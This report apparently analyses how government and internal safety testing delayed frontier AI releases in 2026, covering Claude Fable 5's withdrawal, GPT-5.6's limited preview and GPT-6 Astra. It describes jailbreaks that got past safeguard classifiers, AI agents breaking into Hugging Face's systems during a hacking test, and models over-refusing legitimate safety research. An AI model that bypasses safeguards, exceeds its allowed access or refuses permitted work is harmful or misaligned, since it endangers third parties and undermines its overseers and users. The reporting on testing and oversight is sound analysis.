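If two institutes test a model at the same time, the total time is the length of the longer test. If the second has to wait for the first, the times add up:

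total = US test + time to secure US systems + UK test

The next table leaves out the middle term, because nobody has published how long securing the systems would take.

| Tests | At the same time | One after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5: 7 days (CAISI) and 8 days (UK AISI) | 8 days | 15 days |
| Opus 4.6: 7 days (CAISI) and 3 working days (UK AISI) | 7 days | at least 10 days |
| 20 business days each | 28 days | 56 days |

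UK AISI started testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November. If CAISI had started that day and UK AISI had waited for it to finish, UK AISI's test would have run until 27 November, three days after the actual launch. Two full tests of 20 business days each, run one after the other, would take eight weeks, as long as the average gap between OpenAI's main releases since GPT-5.

These totals become release delays only if the developer waits for both institutes. Anthropic did not wait with Mythos 5.1, so the release was not delayed, but one test was missing. The missing test could matter because the institutes' work does not fully overlap. For Opus 4.5, UK AISI's published findings were about sabotage, while CAISI's red-teaming was about biology.

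The US argument has some merit for a model with strong hacking skills, since every early user is another possible source of a leak. Hurel and colleagues describe the same dilemma with private evaluators, who lack the information they need when developers restrict access for security reasons. But the request affected testers unequally, holding back a government institute that had already handled Astra before release. The British government said it was still working closely with US officials.

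### Whether the tests delayed Claude

Not counting time spent waiting for tests or fixing problems, UK AISI's test could have delayed Opus 4.5 by at most eight days, and CAISI's could have delayed Opus 4.6 by at most a week. Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 on the 56th day after Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5, so the tests account for at most about a seventh of the first gap and a tenth of the second.

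The real delay was probably much smaller, because Anthropic was still changing the models while others tested them. The final Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests slightly less often than the version UK AISI tested, and mentioned tests slightly more often. Anthropic also ran its own slow biology tests on an earlier checkpoint, then used quick automated tests to confirm that the released model performed the same.

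Some fixes also came only with the next model. UK AISI told Anthropic that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused some legitimate requests for help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem and, in its own test, cut the refusal rate from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6. The repair did not delay Opus 4.5's release. A developer can postpone a fix like this because over-cautious refusals are mostly a nuisance, but it could not responsibly postpone fixing a dangerous flaw.

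Sonnet 4.5 is the release most likely to have been delayed by outside testing. UK AISI and Apollo received late checkpoints, and Anthropic found no significant differences between these and the final model on the behaviours it and the testers had studied. If Anthropic had otherwise been ready to launch on 22 September, the tests could have delayed the launch by up to a week. But Anthropic wrote that both testers had sent their findings "on fairly short notice", which suggests that the launch date determined the length of the tests. Outside testing did not stop Anthropic's staff from using several versions of Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary programming in the meantime.

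Outside testing could still have delayed these launches, since a company that expects tests may schedule its launch a week later from the start. In its accounts of these tests, Anthropic does not say whether it would have postponed a launch to wait for results. It launched Opus 4.6 without an assessment from Apollo, but none was pending.

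## GPT-5.6 and the US government's 30-day window

Government institutes tested the Claude models, but Anthropic decided when to launch them. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of customers the government had approved. Everyone else got it 13 days later. The request came about three weeks after President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of new models.

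### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Nearly two weeks earlier, he had postponed signing a previous version because he worried that it would get "in the way" of the American lead in AI, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. Tom's Hardware reported that the earlier draft had a 90-day window. That is longer than all but one of the gaps between OpenAI's main releases since GPT-5. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day testing as mandatory, so the final order may have removed a legal requirement as well as shortening the window by 60 days.

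The review covers only a model's abilities in cyberattack and cyber defence. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to set up the review with other offices. They had to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills and choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

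The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners' early access is meant to let organisations that run critical infrastructure use a powerful model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get a similar one.

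Participation is voluntary, and thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gives the government only three days of access has still taken part. The order imposes no waiting period and does not make release depend on the test results. The window ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, and the order does not set the length of the stage in between. For GPT-5.6, all of the visible delay came in that stage.

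Press accounts often miss these details. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* describes a review 30 days before public release, which turns a maximum into a fixed period and moves the end of the window. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gets the end of the window right but omits "up to", describing "a window of 30 days".

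Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This protects developers less than it seems to, because officials keep every power that other laws give them, as section 5 confirms. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that felt forced to wait could not sue under the clause. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, a power it has under other laws, to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5.

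### From preview to general release

OpenAI started showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held meetings at the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners.

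On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff that the government had asked for a limited launch. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In a memo, he wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" and that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays a report by The Information.

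Altman also spoke to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that Wednesday. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The Information reported that he warned OpenAI against going ahead without the agreement of more agencies. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

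On 26 June OpenAI opened the preview of all three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the strongest; Terra, a mid-range model; and Luna, a fast and cheap one. Partners could use them through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that partners could also use them through Amazon's Bedrock platform.

Accounts of the approval process differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance, and that in practice OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback. Altman's memo to his staff supports the claim that customers needed clearance.

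CAISI, whose small budget limits how much it can test, then ran additional tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for GPT-5.6 (*Scoop*, 2026). Late that night, OpenAI announced a public launch for Thursday and began expanding the preview worldwide. It released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

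### Thirteen visible days

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after the first partners got access. The true release delay may not be 13 days, because it depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model publicly. OpenAI has not published that date, and the evidence is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI lost the full 13 days. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, says that OpenAI limited the launch and delayed the full public release at the government's request. Altman also told staff that this was not the company's preferred way to handle releases.

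Other evidence suggests a smaller loss. Roytburg and Nolan report that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before launch. OpenAI wrote that outside experts would continue this work during the preview, which was also partly meant to show whether the safeguards hindered legitimate users. It also gave its own reasons for a phased release, saying that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model and that GPT-5.6 was a large step up in capability. If OpenAI would have held a two-week preview anyway, the request changed who took part but not the public launch date.

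The delay could also be longer than 13 days, because OpenAI might have been ready to start the preview earlier in June and held it back during its talks with officials. The table gives the delay under four illustrative assumptions, which are not reported plans.

| What OpenAI would have done without the request | Public launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to everyone on 19 June, before the talks were over | 19 June | 20 days |
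| Launch to everyone on 26 June | 26 June | 13 days |
| Hold a one-week preview from 26 June | 3 July | 6 days |
| Finish two weeks of human testing from 26 June, then launch | 10 July | none |

A delay of less than 13 days seems most likely, because OpenAI already expected that it might have to stagger the release and was still testing. This is a judgement about OpenAI's plans, and an internal launch schedule could prove it wrong.

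No published account mentions a change to GPT-5.6 that resulted from CAISI's tests. The preview lasted almost exactly as long as Altman had predicted before it began, which suggests that the tests found no problems that took long enough to fix to upset the schedule.

Some of the wait may have come from poor coordination within the government. For about a month, officials had been able to see what GPT-5.6 could do, but two days before the launch the commerce secretary still wanted more agencies to test it. If those agencies had tested it during that month, their work would have overlapped with OpenAI's preparations instead of coming after them.

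### Who could use the model

OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-5.6 throughout the 13 days and were still testing it. The government's request concerned customers' access, so the capability delay was probably close to zero. The main loss to OpenAI's own work was the time of the experts it sent to Washington and the staff who dealt with officials.

CAISI's testers and about 20 companies also had access, and OpenAI planned to add more companies in the second week. The model was not available to ChatGPT users, most developers and businesses, or most of the security specialists who might have used it for defence. Most customers abroad did not have access until the preview expanded on 7 July.

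Customers waiting for Sol went without OpenAI's strongest model, while those waiting for Terra mostly missed a discount, since OpenAI described it as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. The government's main concern was Sol's hacking ability, but there was also some reason to limit Terra and Luna. OpenAI reported that all three models improved strongly on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, when they had more time to reason.

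The security benefit is harder to judge. A head start helps defenders only if the early users use the time to find and patch flaws. OpenAI did not name its partners, so outsiders cannot tell how many did this work. OpenAI argued that the restriction kept the model from "cyber defenders".

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

After Axios reported the "green light," a White House official disputed the term. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the executive order and called the testing and meetings voluntary. OpenAI also called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation.

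This is probably right as a matter of law, since no published rule barred OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But Lutnick's department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 two weeks earlier, and he had warned OpenAI not to proceed without more agencies' agreement. According to The Information, officials had raised no objection when Anthropic told them of its plans for Fable 5, so OpenAI had reason to want explicit agreement rather than just a lack of objection.

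Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who now often criticises it, argued that the United States had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a statement by Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objecting to political appointees deciding company by company who gets a new model. She co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, so her complaint was about the missing law and process, not oversight itself.

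OpenAI also did not reject testing outright. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked the government "picking the customers". OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". It had accepted the limits because it thought they offered the best route to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has an obvious interest in opposing such limits. Still, a government could have the power to test a model without the power to choose its users.

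A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. In April, Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, and some outside groups confirmed part of the risk. OpenAI's results support the comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. According to Reuters, officials hoped that early access would help them spot threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse.

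OpenAI found that Sol stayed below the "Critical" cyber level in the company's own rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot show what people might do by combining the model with other tools, so a short wait for a second opinion was reasonable. The larger problem was that the government published no standard for GPT-5.6 to meet, so outsiders could not judge whether the go-ahead on 7 July reflected good test results, political agreement or both.

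### The case for a compulsory review

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory review. He writes that a voluntary system lets companies withdraw at any time and leaves the White House to decide on releases by executive order and export directive. He thinks the government already has a veto over releases, so compulsory vetting would not give it a new one. He proposes replacing that veto with an independent judgement, by CAISI or licensed private auditors, of whether a model is safe to release. He wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible.

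Sexton's main example is unequal treatment. He writes that the government restricted only Fable 5, even though GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities. The source he cites compares the two models at coding, not hacking, which weakens the example. He also doesn't discuss GPT-5.6, which the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict weeks before he published the memo in August. That request counts against the idea that officials were singling out Anthropic, but it supports his broader point, since OpenAI got a negotiated preview and Anthropic got an order.

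He also acknowledges that review could cause delays. Developers release frontier models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, higher than the $10 million in the Associated Press report, and wants at least $100 million a year. Compulsory review without that money could create a backlog.

Another objection is that the government could use a review, compulsory or not, to favor its allies. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* reports that analysts who commented on the order in June agreed that some rule was better than none, though several had concerns. It also warns that officials would help choose which companies get early access. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction".

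Fear of political use grew after the administration kept its rules secret. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that secrecy invites suspicion of cronyism when officials clear a model and of a grudge when they restrict one. The article accepts that some test details should stay classified because attackers could use them, but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. Compulsory review would face the same objection unless the law required the criteria to be published.

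### The framework that companies can see

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and on 4 August the White House held staff-level meetings about it with selected companies. Only companies that take part will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that companies left out of the briefing would face a difficult choice, because joining would mean agreeing to terms they had not read. On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

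According to sources who described parts of the framework for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The definition excludes open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This is an odd gap for a security review because, unlike a closed model, an open one stays available even if its developer wants to withdraw it.

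Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the public release, which leaves little room for government testing to overlap with development. If a developer gave the government a finished model for the full 30 days and then held a partner preview as long as GPT-5.6's (13 days), the public would get the model 43 days after it was ready. GPT-5.6 also took about six weeks from the first government preview to public release, but OpenAI was still preparing the model for much of that time.

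Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to the model during the 30-day review, while the model was kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. It did not specify whose employees. If the limit applies to government staff, it is an ordinary protection against leaks and does not burden the developer. If it applies to the developer's staff, it could hold up work on the next model and cause a capability delay of up to 30 days. The first reading fits the executive order better, since the order lists protection against insider risk among the conditions for the government's access.

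The secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends independent assessment by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and published criteria for trusted partners. The proposal doesn't estimate how many days the extra assessment would add, but describes the delay as manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts.

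The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Releases since August do not show whether developers can refuse. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their strongest models to selected organisations first, but both had their own reasons to be careful with models that are good at hacking. The White House's stated policy of testing every new frontier model before the British institute does is better evidence of pressure, because it leaves companies little choice, even if no law enforces it.

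No developer is publicly known to have turned down a request, launched on its own date and suffered no consequences, which would be the best evidence that the window is voluntary. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 while objecting to them, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under a binding order. Companies that do not know what would happen if they refused may well offer the full 30 days to be safe, and that maximum could then become the usual wait.

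## Claude Fable 5: eighteen days offline by government order

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. On 12 June, an export-control order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw the model from every customer. Access returned on 1 July, after 18 full days offline from 13 to 30 June. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

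### Safeguard tests before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it runs with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average.

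In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that in the weeks before launch the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

According to the system card Anthropic published with the model, a public contest drew about 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours of work, but the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. These figures therefore overstate how thoroughly Fable 5 was tested. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Contestants in both had no API access, so they could not automate their attacks heavily or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's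 own automated attacker could rewind, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8.

UK AISI tested the final launch version. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacking computer systems. In about two more days, they extended it to multi-step tasks, with partial success. The institute called these interim results from a "compressed testing window", and it was still testing when Anthropic launched the model.

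### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials, according to PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. At least five other companies also contacted the government between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

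On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but did not explain the threat. The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes ran from the written order instead. Anthropic received that order at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

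David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to the company disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying Anthropic got no details and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly right if Anthropic refused to withdraw the model but was willing to repair a flaw it considered minor.

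### Why everyone lost access

Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required government approval before Anthropic could offer either model to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all customers.

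The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check nationality. A developer that already had them could have kept serving American users on 12 June.

The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign-national employees, so it affected internal deployment, which the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 had not. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. The company has not published how many of them lost access or whether work on its next model slowed.

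The capability delay was probably much shorter than 18 days. American employees could legally keep using the model, and everyone could still use Anthropic's other models, including April's Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview, though slightly more capable, so employees who lost the new model had a close substitute. The order could still have slowed the repair, since foreign-national safeguards researchers would have needed government approval to work with the model.

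### Where the 18 days went

| Dates | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | everyone | Glasswing partners |
| 13–25 June | none | none |
| 26–30 June | none | selected US organisations, after approval on 26 June |
| From 1 July | everyone | selected US organisations |

Anthropic spent some of the time establishing what the Amazon researchers had found. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

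Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and says it does so in over 99% of cases. It did not change the underlying model, as The Tech Portal also reported. That probably saved considerable time, because retraining could have altered the model's behaviour in any area and put earlier test results in doubt. With the new classifier, however, Fable 5 flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

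The repair doesn't explain all of the time offline, however. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, thus came back first. Since its users work without the cyber classifiers, building a better classifier is unlikely to explain its two weeks offline. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic had worked with the government on undisclosed risks, which may explain some of that time.

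Negotiation probably accounts for much of the rest. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Lutnick's letter cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that when he lifted the controls on 30 June, he described the work as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to align the government. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to work beside government testers and computing power for their tests. The two sides were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

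Remediation meant agreeing that there was a problem, building a fix, having it checked and getting permission to switch the model back on. Only the building and checking were technical work. Neither side has published when the classifier was ready or when CAISI finished its check, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 18 days went to engineering and how much to politics.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on the date it had chosen, so the release itself was not delayed. Customers who had planned to start on 13 June waited 18 days, and those who had already built on the model had to replace it overnight.

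### Anthropic's objection and the government's reasons

Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It reasoned that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, every frontier model would be subject to one. GPT-5.5 supports this argument, since UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in that model's cyber safeguards, a more serious flaw than the one Anthropic describes. The government did not order OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.5.

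But the government may have been applying a narrower standard. Officials held that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and Anthropic described the underlying model as the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. Bypassing a weaker model's safeguards the same way would be less dangerous. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also mentions the possibility that China could copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. An administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's unwillingness to address the concerns had damaged trust. A standard that applied only to models this capable, from developers that officials believe will not address their concerns, would halt few releases. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so it is impossible to tell which standard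 the government used.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the Amazon researchers got nothing unusual out of Fable 5. It is weaker evidence about what others could have got with the same method. Testing that would require targets on which the weaker models fail, and Anthropic has not published such a test. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate and said defenders use the method.

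Anthropic's later choices fit its view that the behaviour was mostly harmless. Claude Opus 5, released six weeks after the order, has the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5 except for a looser limit on work with source-code vulnerabilities. Opus 5 is substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting these vulnerabilities, so the looser limit carries less risk.

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can get hold of it. By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique scores low on added capability. Its score for ease of discovery is less clear, since the Amazon researchers found it within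 three days of the launch.

### Whether a longer test would have prevented the shutdown

A longer test could well have found the weakness. UK AISI was making quick progress but had not finished, and the contests had left out the automated methods that a serious attacker would use. If testers had reported the technique before launch, Anthropic could have added the classifier without cutting off anyone's access.

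Finding the Amazon technique before release might not have changed the launch. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it believed the technique had got only requests in that margin past them. It had also launched knowing about UK AISI's partial jailbreak, so it would probably have treated the Amazon finding as another minor flaw to fix after release. The US government had also taken part in the testing and reportedly had not objected to the launch. More days of testing would not have settled which findings should stop a launch, but a threshold agreed in advance might have.

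A longer test also costs the public time. Suppose that extending the tests by *T* days had a probability *p* of preventing the shutdown. The expected gain in days of public access is then

18*p* − *T*

A one-week extension of testing would break even if it had a 7/18 chance, or about 39%, of preventing the 18-day shutdown. An extension of 20 business days would lose more days of access than it saved, even if it were certain to work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* makes a similar argument about the model's biology classifiers. Waiting for more precise ones would have delayed general access "by weeks or months", so the company launched with very broad ones and refined them afterwards.

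The formula counts a day lost before launch the same as a day lost after it. Customers who lose a model in the middle of a project are worse off than customers who get it a week late, so a one-week extension could have been worthwhile at odds well below 39%. If the extension had overlapped with Anthropic's other launch preparations, the break-even point would have been lower still.

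## GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and the review of safety cases

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because its internal rules required stronger safeguards first. In late September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly in alignment tests. As far as is publicly known, no agency ordered either decision, whereas the Commerce Department decided when customers lost access to Claude Fable 5. The two OpenAI cases therefore give an idea of how much a developer's own rules can delay releases.

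### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Both rules can therefore delay a release, but only the Critical rule can delay training.

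In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown software flaws, called zero-days, and build working exploits for them in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's rules also call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Specifying safeguards takes much less time than building them, so a developer could satisfy this rule with a short halt. OpenAI went further in one respect by pausing any Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls, but it continued some training and testing of the model throughout August.

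### From the July break-in to the September launch

The delays began before OpenAI had any worrying results for Astra. In July, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, the hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each workload individually. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training.

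On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal Astra work that lacked the stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

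On 18 August many Astra workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them into more secure environments, starting with safety research. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. It restarted that run on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led tests, it also built a complete attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page file. GPT-5.6 Sol had not produced a working attack on its own in OpenAI's browser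 tests.

OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion. Because its controls applied from the first suspicion, its engineers could strengthen the safeguards while its testers confirmed the finding. If the controls had applied only after confirmation, the work on safeguards would probably have started later and delayed the launch further.

OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September with business customers in Daybreak, its cybersecurity access programme, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

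| Dates | Step | Effect on training | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Delayed some of Astra's training | Probably delayed Astra if its training ended later as a result |
| From 7 August | Pause in Astra work without the stricter controls | Delayed some training and testing | Delayed Astra while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards |
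| Until 28 August | Hold on the largest planned run | Delayed future versions of Astra | None for GPT-6 Astra |
| From 3 September | Staged release | None known | A few days for most paying customers, longer for advanced cybersecurity work |

### How much time Astra lost

OpenAI acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's release, but it had never announced a launch date. Astra came out 27 days after the 7 August announcement, so the cyber finding could have delayed it by at most 27 days, and by that much only if OpenAI would otherwise have launched it on 7 August. The earlier training pause could have added up to 14 days, for a maximum total delay of 41 days.

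The real delay was probably shorter. On 7 August OpenAI was still testing Astra and called it an "upcoming" model, and much of the safeguard work overlapped with that testing. Two to four weeks seems a reasonable estimate, but OpenAI's internal launch plans could prove it wrong.

The delay is barely visible in the release interval. Astra came out 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6, the average gap between OpenAI's main releases since GPT-5. The gap is 69 days if measured from GPT-5.6's limited preview on 26 June. Without the pauses, Astra would presumably have arrived sooner than usual.

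Unlike the government's request over GPT-5.6, OpenAI's rules also caused a capability delay. OpenAI held back the largest run for longer than the two-week pause, and for at least four weeks if the hold began in July. The run was for future versions of Astra, so customers would notice the delay only later, if at all. Smaller-scale training continued during the hold, and its results may have saved time on the large run, so the next model did not necessarily arrive four weeks late.

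OpenAI estimated that its new monitors also need computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the inference (the running of a trained model) they check. On the same chips, an inference job that used to take ten days would take about twelve. If a 56-day release cycle consisted entirely of monitored inference, it would take about 11 days longer. The real increase must be smaller, because much of the cycle is other work and OpenAI can add chips. But every model needs this extra computing power, whereas a pause is temporary.

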